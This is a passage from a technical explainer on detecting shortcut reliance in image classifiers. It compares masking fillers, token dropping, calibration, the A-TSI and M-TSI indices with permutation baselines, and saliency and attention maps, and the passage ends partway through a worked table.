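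The method was tested by removing patches step by step, plotting accuracy against the fraction removed, and measuring the area under the curve. A network that never made a mistake would score 1.

| ResNet-50 and order of removal | Black | Grey | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, random patches | 0.181 | 0.240 | 0.577 |
| Standard training, most salient patches first | 0.340 | 0.374 | 0.484 |
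| Trained with grey patches, random patches | 0.651 | 0.723 | 0.605 |
| Trained with grey patches, most salient patches first | 0.612 | 0.624 | 0.540 |

In the first two rows, where black and grey replace the removed patches, removing random patches did more damage than removing the most important ones, which is absurd. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that the important patches form a blob, while random patches are scattered and form a maze. With layer masking, removing the most important patches did more damage, as expected.

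Layer masking also improved LIME. In a test on 512 pictures, the 20 patches that LIME scored highest were covered in grey. The classifier's accuracy was then 0.70 when LIME had used black to stand in for removed regions, 0.61 when it had used grey, and 0.33 when it had used layer masking. Lower accuracy means that LIME had found patches that mattered more. Covering the patches in grey should have favoured the scores LIME produced with grey, so the result is fairly strong.

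The last two rows reverse the ranking. This version of ResNet-50 was often trained on images with grey patches, and plain grey worked better for it than layer masking. The same was true of EfficientNet and MobileNet-v3, which were also trained with grey patches. The right filler therefore depends on how the network was trained, which an analyst should find out before choosing a filler.

A filler that leaks the hidden content, as blur may do, can also keep accuracy high on masked pictures, so high accuracy doesn't prove that a filler is good. Layer masking doesn't leak the hidden pixels, but grey and black fillers can still leak the object's shape.

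### Training and correcting for missing regions

If black squares confuse a network because it has never seen them, training it on pictures with black squares should help. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 and ViT-S with half of the patches removed at random. After retraining, ResNet-50 changed its predictions far less often when they masked a picture, and its LIME scores clearly beat random ones. ViT-S, which they retrained with dropped tokens, behaved almost exactly as before.

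Retraining takes time and, more importantly, produces a different network. If the original classifier relied on the copyright tag, the retrained one may rely on it less, since the tag was missing from many of its training pictures. It may also rely more on the background, since the horse was often partly hidden. A map of the retrained network therefore cannot establish what the original does. Retraining makes most sense for developers who haven't released their classifier yet and can include masked pictures in its training from the start.

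Training with random grey squares makes a network less sensitive to grey regions, but the network can still classify an image by the shape of the removed region. Balasubramanian and Feizi repeated their scrambled-mask test on the ResNet-50 trained this way and found that it still used the outline of the mask for classes such as sunglasses and megaliths.

Sridhar and colleagues leave the network alone and correct its output. Their method, MCal, takes the vector of logits $z$ that the network gives for a masked picture and replaces it with

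$$R(z) = Wz + b,$$

where $W$ is a matrix and $b$ a vector. They choose both so that the corrected prediction on a masked picture matches, as often as possible, the network's prediction on the complete one. They fit a separate correction for each level of masking, from one-sixteenth of the picture to fifteen-sixteenths, and each takes seconds to compute.

To measure the bias, they compare how often the network predicts each class on masked pictures, $P'(c)$, with how often it does so on complete ones, $P(c)$:

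$$D = \sum_c P'(c)\,\log\frac{P'(c)}{P(c)}.$$

$D$ is 0 if masking doesn't change a network's predictions, and 0.37 (using natural logarithms) if the network classifies half of the complete scans as healthy but 90 per cent of the masked ones. On medical images, text and tables, MCal often reduced $D$ more than retraining or changing the model to accept missing inputs did. But it usually did worse than retraining when it used one correction for all levels of masking.

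The measure $D$ has two weaknesses for detecting shortcuts. It misses errors that cancel out. If masking changed the prediction for half of the horses to "donkey" and for as many donkeys to "horse", $D$ would be 0. It also counts some correct changes as bias. When a mask covers the whole tumour, "healthy" is a sensible answer, but MCal is trained to restore the original prediction. MCal might also shrink the drop that reveals reliance on a copyright tag. It cannot restore the information from one particular tag, because $W$ and $b$ are the same for every picture, but its effect on real shortcuts needs testing.

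MCal is less practical with many classes because it has more parameters to fit. It has six for two classes, but about a million for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Sridhar and colleagues warn of overfitting in such cases and suggest a matrix with fewer parameters.

### Whether a dropped token leaves a natural input

Token dropping needs no filler. Kang and colleagues claim that an image with a deleted token stays within the model's "natural input space", so the fall in confidence reflects only the lost information. The claim about input space is doubtful, because a standard vision transformer trains only on complete sequences, never on 195 tokens out of 196.

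A model that accepts incomplete inputs may still handle them badly. *Missingness Bias Calibration* reports that, in a test outside image classification, XGBoost became more biased on two medical tables when Sridhar and colleagues used its built-in support for missing values. XGBoost is a decision-tree method. For transformers, *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) removes patches by setting their attention weights to zero, which excludes them from the calculation much as deletion would. It recommends either training the model with random masking or fine-tuning it afterwards, so that it responds sensibly when patches are missing.

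Dropping tokens also leaves information about the gap. Each token carries a code for its position in the picture, and Jain and colleagues keep the original codes when they drop tokens. If someone drops every token of an obelisk, the missing positions trace a coarse obelisk. The position codes could in principle reveal that shape, though only an experiment can show whether a given model uses it. It therefore does not follow that token dropping would make a transformer completely insensitive to the shape of the mask, which is what Balasubramanian and Feizi write.

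Deletion changes the attention weights too. In the first layer, the weights with which a token draws on all the others add up to one. If token $k$ had weight $a_k$, deleting it multiplies each of the remaining weights by

$$\frac{1}{1-a_k}.$$

If 197 tokens (196 patches and one extra token used to produce the classification) have equal weight, deleting one patch raises each remaining token's weight by about half a per cent, and deleting 98 patches roughly doubles it. Dropping a single token is therefore a mild disturbance unless that token had an unusually large weight, but dropping half of the picture is a severe one.

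The best evidence for token dropping is that retraining ViT-S with missing tokens hardly changed its behaviour. If missing tokens had badly disturbed the original model, retraining should have had a larger effect. This supports dropping tokens from ViT-S without retraining, but the evidence is based on how often predictions changed over thousands of pictures. Two models could have the same rate of changed predictions and still give different scores to the tokens of a particular picture.

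The agreement across filler colours is no evidence that the explanations are meaningful. ViT-S gave identical LIME explanations for all eight colours because a dropped token has no colour, so all eight tests were equivalent. Jain and colleagues note that the explanations are consistent "by construction". A program that gave every picture the same meaningless map would show the same agreement.

Comparisons between models need particular care. The small confidence losses that Kang and colleagues found in the model trained to reconstruct missing patches may partly reflect its training on incomplete pictures. If so, they would not mean that the model relied less on any one cue.

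### Zeroing a token is different from deleting it

Some programs "remove" a token by replacing its vector with zeros. The zero vector stays in the sequence, where other tokens still attend to it, and it may be unlike anything the model has processed. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) showed that this method can exaggerate how much a model depends on a token's content.

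Researchers studied register tokens, extra tokens that belong to no patch and that some transformers use to store information about the whole image. In DINOv3, a model trained without labels, they set all four registers to zero after every layer and then classified pictures with a linear classifier applied to the model's output. Accuracy fell from 62.0 to 25.4 per cent. When they instead replaced the registers with their average over many pictures, with matching random noise or with the registers of other pictures, accuracy stayed between 62.0 and 62.1 per cent. Zeroing alone would have suggested that the registers held essential information, but the model needed something that looked like a register, and the content specific to the picture hardly mattered.

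Two further controls support this conclusion. Replacing the token used for classification with an average reduced accuracy to 0.1 per cent, the level of guessing, so such replacements can reveal a real dependence on content. Zeroing four random patch tokens lowered accuracy by at most 1 percentage point in the small models and 2.3 in the larger ones, so the damage from zeros was specific to the registers.

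That second control also limits what the result means for image regions, since replacing patch tokens with zeros did little harm. In addition, Parodi and colleagues replaced tokens at every layer, whereas token dropping deletes them once, at the input. Their work is therefore not evidence against dropping patch tokens, but it is a good reason to check that a program described as dropping tokens really deletes them, and to distrust any large effect that appears with only one kind of replacement.

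### A procedure for removing regions

1. In a vision transformer, delete the tokens before the first attention layer and leave the position codes of the others unchanged. If the edge of a region cuts through a patch, drop the whole patch, as Jain and colleagues do.

2. In a convolutional network, find out whether training included masked pictures and, if so, in which colour. Then score every region with at least two unlike fillers. Black and grey are too similar, since both leave a flat shape with a hard edge. Grey and blur make a better pair, because blur has the opposite fault of leaving some content behind. Layer masking can take the place of either.

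3. Trust a region's score only if it has the same sign and a similar rank with both fillers. If the two disagree, edit the picture by hand, for example by copying nearby grass over the copyright tag.

4. Remove random regions of equal size from the same picture as a control, with token dropping as well as with fillers. Match the shape too, because scattered squares do more damage than a single block. If removing the tag lowers the log-odds more than removing any of 99 random regions does, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 100, assuming the tag is no different from the rest. With two fillers this takes about 200 runs, roughly the cost of one leave-one-out map.

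5. Check the saved logits for the class that gains. If "crossword puzzle" gains wherever the mask goes, the filler is to blame. Random regions do not expose every such error, since a black shape may suggest a black grouse only when it covers the bird, which is why the second filler is still necessary.

6. Before concluding anything from a picture with the whole object masked, put the same mask on an unrelated picture. If a sunglasses-shaped patch on a photograph of a lawn produces the answer "sunglasses", the mask has given the object away.

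## Turning region scores into a measure of shortcut reliance

An influence map shows which parts of one picture the model relies on, but inspecting the maps for a whole dataset by eye is impractical. Kang and colleagues therefore reduce each map to two numbers that compare the influence of tokens outside the object with that of tokens inside it. They locate the object using the bounding boxes from ImageNet's validation set.

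Let $B_{\text{in}}$ be the set of $n_{\text{in}}$ tokens inside the box, $B_{\text{out}}$ the set of $n_{\text{out}}$ tokens outside it, and $\Delta_i$ the influence score of token $i$. The Average Token Spuriosity Index divides the average score outside the box by the average score inside:

$$\text{A-TSI} = \frac{\frac{1}{n_{\text{out}}}\sum_{i\in B_{\text{out}}}\Delta_i}{\frac{1}{n_{\text{in}}}\sum_{i\in B_{\text{in}}}\Delta_i}.$$

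The Maximum Token Spuriosity Index uses only the highest score on each side:

$$\text{M-TSI} = \frac{\max_{i\in B_{\text{out}}}\Delta_i}{\max_{i\in B_{\text{in}}}\Delta_i}.$$

Kang and colleagues interpret a value between 0 and 1 as a sign that the prediction relies mainly on the object, and a value above 1 as a sign of a possible shortcut.

A-TSI closely resembles the earlier outside-inside relevance ratio, which Lapuschkin and colleagues used to compare their two classifiers. The ratio has the same form, but instead of influence it averages relevance passed backwards through the model. The Fisher vector classifier generally had higher ratios than the neural network, especially for boats and aeroplanes, which appear against water and sky. Its ratio for sheep was low because the wool that the classifier relied on lies inside the box.

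### One watermark, two answers

Suppose the box around an object covers 36 tokens, which leaves 160 outside. The tokens inside have an average score of 0.010 and a highest score of 0.04. The tokens outside have an average of only 0.002, but one of them, covering a watermark, scores 0.10. Then

$$\text{A-TSI} = \frac{0.002}{0.010} = 0.2, \qquad \text{M-TSI} = \frac{0.10}{0.04} = 2.5.$$

A-TSI indicates that the model relies mainly on the object, while M-TSI indicates that it may have a strong shortcut. The watermark token causes the disagreement. It accounts for almost a third of the influence outside the box, but A-TSI averages that influence over 160 tokens, so removing the token from the calculation would lower A-TSI only from 0.20 to 0.14. Even if the model lost all its confidence without the watermark, so that the token scored 1, the average outside the box would be 0.0076 and A-TSI would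 be 0.76. No single token in this picture could push A-TSI above 1, however much the model depended on it.

M-TSI has the opposite weakness. If the watermark were gone and the 160 outside tokens all showed grass, each scoring 0.012, A-TSI would be 1.2 but M-TSI only 0.3. A-TSI is therefore better suited to cues spread over the background, and M-TSI to small, concentrated ones.

Negative scores complicate both indices. The published method keeps the sign of each score, while an earlier version, *Detecting Regional Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers via Token Discarding* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025), used absolute values. The choice matters for the picture of a sports car that was classified as a "horse" after a copyright tag was pasted onto it. Suppose the tag scores −0.40 for the true class, the highest-scoring token on the car scores 0.02, and the highest-scoring of the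 other tokens outside the car scores 0.001. M-TSI is then 20 with absolute values but only 0.05 with signed scores, which makes the picture look harmless.

Using absolute values detects the tag, but it also counts evidence against the label as reliance on the background. A cat beside a labelled dog would raise the index even if the model recognised the dog by its face. Keeping the signs and calculating the index for both the predicted and the true class is clearer.

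### The ImageNet results

Kang and colleagues applied the indices to 38,775 ImageNet validation images, after excluding 11,221 whose boxes covered more than 160 of the 196 tokens. They compared three versions of ViT-B/16. One had only supervised training, on labeled images. DINO was first trained without labels to match the output of another network, and MAE (masked autoencoder) was first trained to reconstruct missing patches. All three models classified 26,317 of the images correctly, and at least one model misclassified each of the other 12,458.

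On the first set, the mean M-TSI was 0.64 for the supervised model, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE. The corresponding mean A-TSI values were 0.54, 0.33 and 0.61, which rank the models in the same order. Since all three models were tested on the same pictures with the same boxes, differences in object size or annotation cannot explain DINO's lower values. Kang and colleagues suggest that DINO may be the most robust of the three, and credit its training method. The scores support the narrower claim that DINO's influence was more concentrated inside the boxes, but establishing robustness would require a test on pictures in which the background cues have changed. There is also reason to be cautious about MAE's high values, because its influence scores were small, and a ratio of small scores is easily distorted.

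On the second set, the differences between models mostly disappeared, with mean M-TSI values of 0.94, 0.83 and 0.84. Kang and colleagues conclude that correctly classified pictures generally have lower scores regardless of object size. Their figures support this for small objects but not for large ones. For objects covering 121 to 160 tokens, mean M-TSI was higher on the correct set than on the other, at 0.51 versus 0.39 for the supervised model and 0.57 versus 0.40 for MAE.

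Object size made a large difference even among correctly classified pictures:

| Tokens in the box | M-TSI, supervised | M-TSI, DINO | M-TSI, MAE | A-TSI, supervised | A-TSI, DINO | A-TSI, MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| 41–80 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| 81–120 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| 121–160 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.71 |

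M-TSI falls as the object grows, which Kang and colleagues take as evidence that it detects shortcuts better when objects are small. A-TSI rises steadily with object size for every model in these figures, although Kang and colleagues describe it as consistent across sizes. The two indices therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether models rely more on the background when the object is small.

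On the correct set, the classes space bar, puck and ping-pong ball had the three highest mean M-TSI values for all three models, ranging from 2.56 to 4.99, and rapeseed was also in every top ten. Values were higher on the second set, up to 7.73 for cockatoo with MAE, but no class was in the top ten for all three models. The second set has only about 12 pictures per class on average, and fewer for classes that models rarely get wrong. In a class with 12 pictures, a single picture with an M-TSI of 80 can raise the mean by almost 7, so the rankings on the second set are weak evidence about whole classes.

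Kang and colleagues also show pictures that score high because the most influential tokens cover a watermark instead of the object. These are good examples of what M-TSI can find, and readers can check them by eye. But they were selected, so they do not show how often watermarks influence these models. The maps also cannot show whether the same watermark is associated with one class throughout the training data.

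### When the ratio breaks down

A-TSI divides by the average influence inside the box, so it is unstable when that average is close to zero. If the average is 0.002 outside and 0.0001 inside, A-TSI is 20. If the inside average is −0.0001 instead, A-TSI is −20, although the two maps are almost identical. If both averages are negative, say −0.02 outside and −0.01 inside, A-TSI is 2, which looks like a shortcut even though removing a typical token anywhere raises the model's confidence. Kang and colleagues' interpretation covers only positive values.

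The denominator can be small even when the model relies on the object. If a model can recognise a horse equally well by its head, its legs or its outline, these cues are redundant and every token on the horse scores close to zero. A patch of grass with a score of 0.002 can then produce a very large M-TSI, even though removing the whole horse would make the prediction fail. Redundancy may also partly explain why A-TSI rises with object size, since the evidence for a large object is spread over more tokens that can substitute for one another.

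Misclassified pictures are especially vulnerable because the model often has little confidence in the true class, so removing a token can't lower that confidence much. In their second set, Kang and colleagues found that M-TSI was highest for predictions with confidence below 25 per cent. For the supervised model, the mean was 1.13 in this group, compared with 0.77 to 0.87 at higher confidence. They conclude that an uncertain model is more likely to rely on non-core features. But small, noisy scores could produce the same pattern, and A-TSI varied much less, from 0.47 to 0.54.

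If the published figures used signed scores, A-TSI should vary greatly on this set, because many of the inside averages would be close to zero or negative. Its standard deviation was only 0.34 for the supervised model, which is easier to explain if the figures used absolute values. Some of the high scores on misclassified pictures would then come from objects that drew the model towards another answer.

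Averaging M-TSI across pictures also gives too much weight to high ratios. If one picture has an M-TSI of 4 and another has 0.25, influence outside the box is four times as high as inside it in the first and a quarter as high in the second. The two should balance at 1, but their mean is 2.1. Averaging the logarithms or reporting the median avoids this. For DINO's correctly classified small objects, the standard deviation of M-TSI was 1.44, more than twice the mean of 0.64, so a few pictures with very high values probably had a large effect on the mean.

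Researchers have also designed measures that cannot grow without limit. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds, Backgrounds* (2022) adds noise to the object and to the background in turn. If $p_{\text{fg}}$ is the model's confidence in the true class with noise on the object, $p_{\text{bg}}$ its confidence with noise on the background, and $\bar{p}$ the average of the two, the relative foreground sensitivity of a picture is

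$$\frac{p_{\text{bg}}-p_{\text{fg}}}{2\min(\bar{p},\,1-\bar{p})}.$$

The denominator is the largest gap possible between two confidences with that average, so the result always lies between −1 and 1. If $p_{\text{bg}}$ is 0.8 and $p_{\text{fg}}$ is 0.6, the result is 0.33, meaning that noise on the object lowers confidence more than noise on the background. The limit stops one picture from dominating an average over many pictures, but a difference too small to be meaningful can still produce the highest score. For example, the result is 1 when $p_{\text{bg}}$ is 0.002 and $p_{\text{fg}}$ is 0.

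Another option is to use only the order of the scores. *Restricting the Flow* (2020) measures what share of the $n$ highest-scoring pixels falls inside a box of $n$ pixels. It rejected summing the scores because a few extreme pixels could dominate the sum. The measure has a simple chance level when applied to tokens. If the box contains 36 tokens and the scores are unrelated to the object, about 18 per cent of the top 36 tokens should fall inside it. But like A-TSI, this measure would barely respond to a single strong watermark token.

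With any measure, it helps to report the influence inside and outside the object's box separately, and to leave the ratio blank when the inside value is too small to distinguish from the effect of removing random regions. Removing the whole object shows whether the inside value is low because the object's parts are redundant or because the classifier doesn't use the object.

### A larger group has a higher maximum

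M-TSI has another fault, which would remain even if every score were positive and free of noise. The highest of 160 numbers tends to be higher than the highest of 36 numbers of the same kind. Suppose that the scores are exchangeable, meaning that any score is equally likely to belong to any token, so the box has no connection with influence. The top token then falls outside a 36-token box with probability

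$$\frac{n_{\text{out}}}{n_{\text{in}}+n_{\text{out}}} = \frac{160}{196} \approx 0.82.$$

In 82 per cent of such pictures, M-TSI would therefore exceed 1 by chance alone. The rate is about 90 per cent for a 20-token box, 69 per cent for 60 tokens, 49 per cent for 100 and 29 per cent for 140. A value of 1 means an even balance for A-TSI, but for M-TSI it means this only when the box covers half of the picture.

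How far this shifts the average depends on how the scores are distributed. As an illustration, suppose they follow an exponential distribution, in which most values are small and a few are large. If the mean is $\mu$, the expected highest of $n$ scores is

$$\mu\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\dots+\frac{1}{n}\right).$$

The expected maximum outside is 1.60 times the expected maximum inside when 20 tokens are inside and 176 are outside, but 0.84 times when 140 are inside and 56 are outside. The ratio falls by a factor of 1.9 even though the object plays no part in the calculation.

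Between the smallest and largest objects in the ImageNet study, M-TSI fell by a factor of 1.7 for the supervised model and 1.5 for MAE, which the size of the groups alone could explain. It fell by a factor of 2.7 for DINO, so there may also be a real effect, but a few extreme pictures could easily have inflated DINO's mean for the smallest objects. The small-object results are therefore poor evidence that models rely more on the background when objects are small, or that M-TSI is better at detecting this reliance in those cases. A mean of 0.88 for small objects may even indicate that the model concentrated strongly on them, since chance would give a value well above 1.

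The same reasoning applies to the ranking of classes. A ping-pong ball often occupies one token, and if the scores were exchangeable, the top token would fall outside a one-token box in 99.5 per cent of pictures. In the exponential illustration, the expected maximum score outside the box is 5.9 times the expected score of the token inside it. The class averages for ping-pong ball, between 3.18 and 4.83, are below 5.9, so the high index does not show that a model recognises ping-pong balls by the table and the players, although it may well do so.

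### A permutation baseline

A permutation test solves this by comparing each picture's M-TSI with the values the same scores would give if they were unrelated to the box. The test shuffles the 196 scores among the tokens many times, keeping the box fixed, and recalculates the index after each shuffle. It needs no further runs of the model.

For an M-TSI above 1, there is an exact formula for the share of shuffles that would give at least as high a value. Let $k$ be the number of outside tokens that score higher than the best token inside. A shuffle matches or exceeds the observed index only if all $k$ of those tokens land outside the box again, which has probability

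$$P = \prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{n_{\text{out}}-j}{196-j}.$$

If the watermark token in the example is the only one that scores above 0.04, then $k=1$ and $P$ is 0.82, so an M-TSI of 2.5 is quite ordinary for a box of this size. A value of 25 would be too, because $P$ depends on how many outside tokens score higher than the best inside token, not on how much higher they score. For a 36-token box, $P$ drops below 0.05 only when at least 15 outside tokens score higher than every token inside.

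A $P$ of 0.82 does not rule out reliance on the watermark. Removing that token lowered the model's confidence by 0.10, and this effect can be tested by comparing it with the change from removing other regions of the same size. The permutation baseline tests a different claim, that more of the influence lies outside the object than the size of the box would predict. One token is rarely enough to test that claim, so the baseline is most useful for sets of images.

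For a set of pictures, the comparison takes four steps:

1. For each picture, record whether the top token lies outside the box, and calculate $n_{\text{out}}/196$.

2. Compare the share of pictures whose top token lies outside with the average of $n_{\text{out}}/196$. In 1,000 pictures with 36-token boxes, about 816 should have an M-TSI above 1 by chance. If only 400 do, the model favours the object, although the uncorrected index would flag 40 per cent of the pictures.

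3. To compare classes or object sizes, shuffle each picture's scores 1,000 times, take the median of the shuffled M-TSI values and divide the observed M-TSI by it. A result of 1 then means the same for a ping-pong ball as for a bus.

4. Repeat the comparison with boxes borrowed from other pictures. Lay a few hundred boxes of similar size over the unshuffled map and count how many give an M-TSI at least as high as the picture's own box does.

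The last step matters because neighbouring tokens are not exchangeable. A watermark that covers five tokens may produce five high scores side by side. If these are the only scores above those inside a 36-token box, shuffling treats them as five separate pieces of evidence and gives a $P$ of 0.36. Borrowed boxes keep them together and also allow for the way people take photographs. *Corner Cases* (Fatima, Jung and Keuper, 2025) showed that objects in ImageNet cluster around the centre and rarely appear in the corners. A box in a random position would often land on an empty corner, which would make almost any central box look influential by comparison.

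### Other reasons for a high score

A score that stays high after this correction shows that the model depends on regions outside the box, but the cause may not be a shortcut. Kang and colleagues examined several hundred high-scoring pictures and found four recurring causes of the high scores.

The first is a bad or inconsistent box. In one picture of rapeseed the box covers a few plants, while in another it covers the whole field. If the model uses the field in both, only the first picture gets a high score. A bad box raises the index for every model that recognises the object, so a class that ranks high for all three models may have an annotation problem instead of a shortcut.

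Other pictures contain a second object associated with the label, such as the players, helmets and uniforms in sports pictures. This is the cause most likely to be a real shortcut, since a model that detects hockey players can predict "puck" without detecting a puck. Very small objects, such as balls, encourage the same behaviour because the model may be unable to detect them and has to rely on the scene.

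The last cause is a pair of classes whose images are almost the same. ImageNet has separate classes for typewriter keyboards and space bars, and Kang and colleagues show nearly identical images from both. The box for "space bar" covers only the bar, but a person would also need the surrounding keys to recognise it. A high index is therefore almost unavoidable, and it reflects the labels more than the model.

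Independent evidence supports the high ranking of some classes. Fatima and colleagues used a generative model to paint over the objects in ImageNet's validation pictures and ran ConvNeXt-Base, a convolutional network, on the results. Volleyball, basketball and geyser were among the classes it still recognised most often, and each is also in the M-TSI top ten for two of the three transformers. This test avoids the problem of comparing two maxima, although the painted-in background could restore parts of an object, such as a geyser's steam. Across all classes, smaller and more off-centre objects correlated weakly with higher accuracy on the painted-over pictures. Classifiers therefore probably rely somewhat more on the background when objects are small, but the difference is smaller than the uncorrected M-TSI suggests.

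Puck, space bar, volleyball and balance beam each rank high in at least one model and also belong to Hard ImageNet, a set of 15 classes with strong spurious cues. *SpurLens* (2025) searched these classes for objects that mislead multimodal language models, which accept both pictures and text. In one comparison, it selected a goalie stick as the cue for pucks in all three models tested. The overlap suggests which cues to test in the vision transformers but cannot confirm them, because *SpurLens* tested different models and Hard ImageNet's objects also tend to be small.

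### Boxes and segmentation masks

A segmentation mask follows the outline of an object, so it should separate core from non-core regions better than a box. Kang and colleagues repeated the calculation with masks on 12,419 validation images, 7,117 of which all three models had classified correctly. The index changed by less than 0.05 in most cases, which suggests that the crudeness of the boxes is not the main weakness of the averages.

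The two indices tended to move in opposite directions. Suppose the mask in the earlier example covers only 20 of the 36 tokens in the box, and the other 16 show background with an average score of 0.002. Excluding those 16 tokens raises the average score inside from 0.010 to 0.0164, so A-TSI falls from 0.20 to 0.12. But if the token that scored 0.04 lies on the edge of the object and the mask leaves it out, the highest score inside may drop to 0.03, which would raise M-TSI from 2.5 to 3.3. Because one misplaced token at the edge can change M-TSI, an analyst should check whether the result holds when the mask grows by one token in every direction.

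Some pictures changed much more, mainly those with diagonal or sparse objects that fill little of their boxes. Kang and colleagues also found that some masks reflect a different view of what the class includes, so an unusual score may come from either annotation. Neither a box nor a mask can reveal a cue that lies on the object.

### Mammograms and the missing validation

To try the method on a medical problem, Kang and colleagues trained three vision transformers to classify invasive breast masses on VinDr-Mammo, a public collection of mammograms. They report that the models came close to the best published performance. They treated the breast area as the inside region when computing the indices, and they show examples with low and high scores.

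A high score is easier to interpret here than on ImageNet, because little outside the breast could show a breast mass. The examples are therefore a good reason to inspect these models further. But Kang and colleagues chose them to illustrate the method, and without a rate over the whole dataset, they do not show whether the problem affects many patients or only a few. High-scoring pictures also do not establish that a model would do worse at another hospital. Low scores are even less informative, because the inside region is the whole breast and not just the mass. A model that relied on healthy tissue, or on a marker a radiologist had placed over the breast, would still appear to use the right region.

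Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated the influence scores or the indices against true labels of spurious correlations, which large datasets rarely have. Instead, they compare their results with Grad-CAM (a saliency method) and attention maps, and run a masking test and a noise-based check. These are partial substitutes, and none uses a model whose shortcuts are known in advance.

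This gap weakens their advice to prefer M-TSI over A-TSI. They consider M-TSI more consistent and reliable, particularly for large objects, where A-TSI averages over many tokens. The watermark example supports this for small, concentrated cues. But without known shortcuts, no one can count how many each index finds or misses, or how often it raises a false alarm. A higher score on a suspicious picture does not by itself show better detection.

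## Reading saliency and attention maps on the same images

An influence map takes 197 runs of the model per image. An attention map takes one run, and a gradient map takes one run and one backward pass. If attention and gradient maps ranked regions in the same order as removal, they could replace it. Kang and colleagues checked this on their ImageNet images and found good agreement for one model's attention maps but poor agreement in most other cases. Much of the disagreement comes from the formulas used to compute the maps.

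### Maps made from slopes

The simplest saliency map is the input gradient. For a pixel with value $x_i$ and a class with logit $z_c$, it is

$$G_i=\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i},$$

the rate at which the logit changes as the pixel changes slightly. Removing a region is a large change, and a slope can be a bad guide to it. Suppose a watermark token has visibility $a$, from 0 (gone) to 1 (fully visible), and the model's output is

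$$f(a)=0.3+0.6\min(1,\,2a).$$

The watermark has its full effect on the output once it is half visible. At full visibility ($a=1$) the slope is therefore zero, so a gradient map leaves the watermark blank, even though removing it lowers the output by 0.6. A gradient map can also highlight a region whose replacement barely changes the output, because the output may fluctuate as a pixel gets lighter or darker and the slope can be steep at the pixel's exact value.

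Some methods multiply the gradient by the input, $x_i\,\partial z_c/\partial x_i$. This product estimates how much $z_c$ would fall if pixel $i$ were set to zero, assuming the slope stays constant. The estimate is exact for a linear model, but it is still 0 for the watermark token.

Integrated Gradients follows the whole path instead. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give its formula as

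$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-\bar{x}_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(\bar{x}+\alpha(x-\bar{x})\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha,$$

where $\bar{x}$ is a baseline image that stands for the absence of content. The method fades the picture in from the baseline and averages the slopes along the way. For the watermark token the slope is 1.2 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the score is 0.6, the same as the effect of removal.

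Integrated Gradients and leave-one-out can still differ when regions are redundant. If either of two watermark tokens is enough to produce the full effect, so that $f=0.3+0.6\min(1,a+b)$, Integrated Gradients gives each token 0.3, as the Shapley value does, while leave-one-out gives each token zero. The baseline in Integrated Gradients has the same weakness as a filler. With a black baseline, $x_i-\bar{x}_i$ is zero for every black pixel, so the black lettering of a copyright notice gets a score of zero even if the model depends on it.

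Grad-CAM works on the network's internal features. In a convolutional network, the last convolutional layer produces a stack of small grids, or channels, each recording where the network found one learned pattern. If $A^k_{uv}$ is the activity of channel $k$ at position $(u,v)$ of a grid with $n$ positions, Grad-CAM computes

$$w_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{uv}},\qquad M_{uv}=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k A^k_{uv}\Big).$$

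Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight, its average gradient over the whole grid. A channel that responds to text therefore gets the same weight wherever text appears, even if the logit depends on the text in only one place. Grad-CAM also sets negative values in the map to zero, which removes evidence against the class. If a copyright tag makes the classifier label a sports car "horse", the map for "sports car" is likely to be blank over the tag. The map is also coarse, because ResNet-50 has only a 7 by 7 grid for a 224 by 224 pixel image, a quarter as many cells as a vision transformer has tokens.

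Applying Grad-CAM to a vision transformer also requires choosing where in the network to take the features from, and the map depends on that choice. In the usual design, the classifier uses only the class token, an extra token that gathers information from the patches. The patch tokens from the last layer don't affect the prediction, so their gradients are all zero, and the analyst has to take the features from an earlier point.

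Layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind the horse heatmaps, starts with the class score and divides it among the units of the layer below, then repeats this down to the pixels. If unit $i$ has activity $h_i$ and connects to unit $j$ with weight $w_{ij}$, the basic rule is

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{h_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}h_{i'}w_{i'j}}\,R_j.$$

Suppose a unit receives 3 from a tag and 1 from a horse, subtracts a threshold of 2 and outputs the remaining 2. The rule gives the tag 1.5 and the horse 0.5. Removing the tag lowers the output by 2, and removing the horse lowers it by 1. The numbers differ because the relevance scores divide up the existing output, while removal makes the unit calculate a new one.

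Researchers use several versions of the rule, some of which treat positive and negative contributions differently, so a relevance map is hard to interpret unless its rule is named. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that one common version equals gradient times input in a standard type of network without thresholds. In those networks, relevance has the same problem with saturation as the gradient.

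### What an attention weight leaves out

In each layer of a vision transformer, the class token collects a weighted sum of vectors from the other tokens. If $a_k$ is its attention weight on token $k$ and $v_k$ is that token's value vector, the content on offer, the class token receives

$$o=\sum_k a_k v_k.$$

Most layers do this several times in parallel, in units called heads. A raw attention map shows only the weights $a_k$, usually averaged over the last layer's heads.

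A model with one layer, one head and three tokens is enough to show the problem. It labels an image of a sports car, with a copyright tag pasted on, as either "horse" or "car". Let $a_k$ be the attention on token $k$, and let $s_k$ be the amount that the token's value vector adds to the margin for "horse" per unit of attention. The margin is then $m=\sum_k a_k s_k$.

| Token | Attention $a_k$ | Effect per unit $s_k$ | Contribution $a_k s_k$ | Confidence in "horse" after deletion | Influence score |
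|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.92 | −0.19 |
| Car | 0.3 | −10 | −3 | 1.00 | −0.27 |
| Tag | 0.1 | 40 | 4 | 0.03 | 0.70 |

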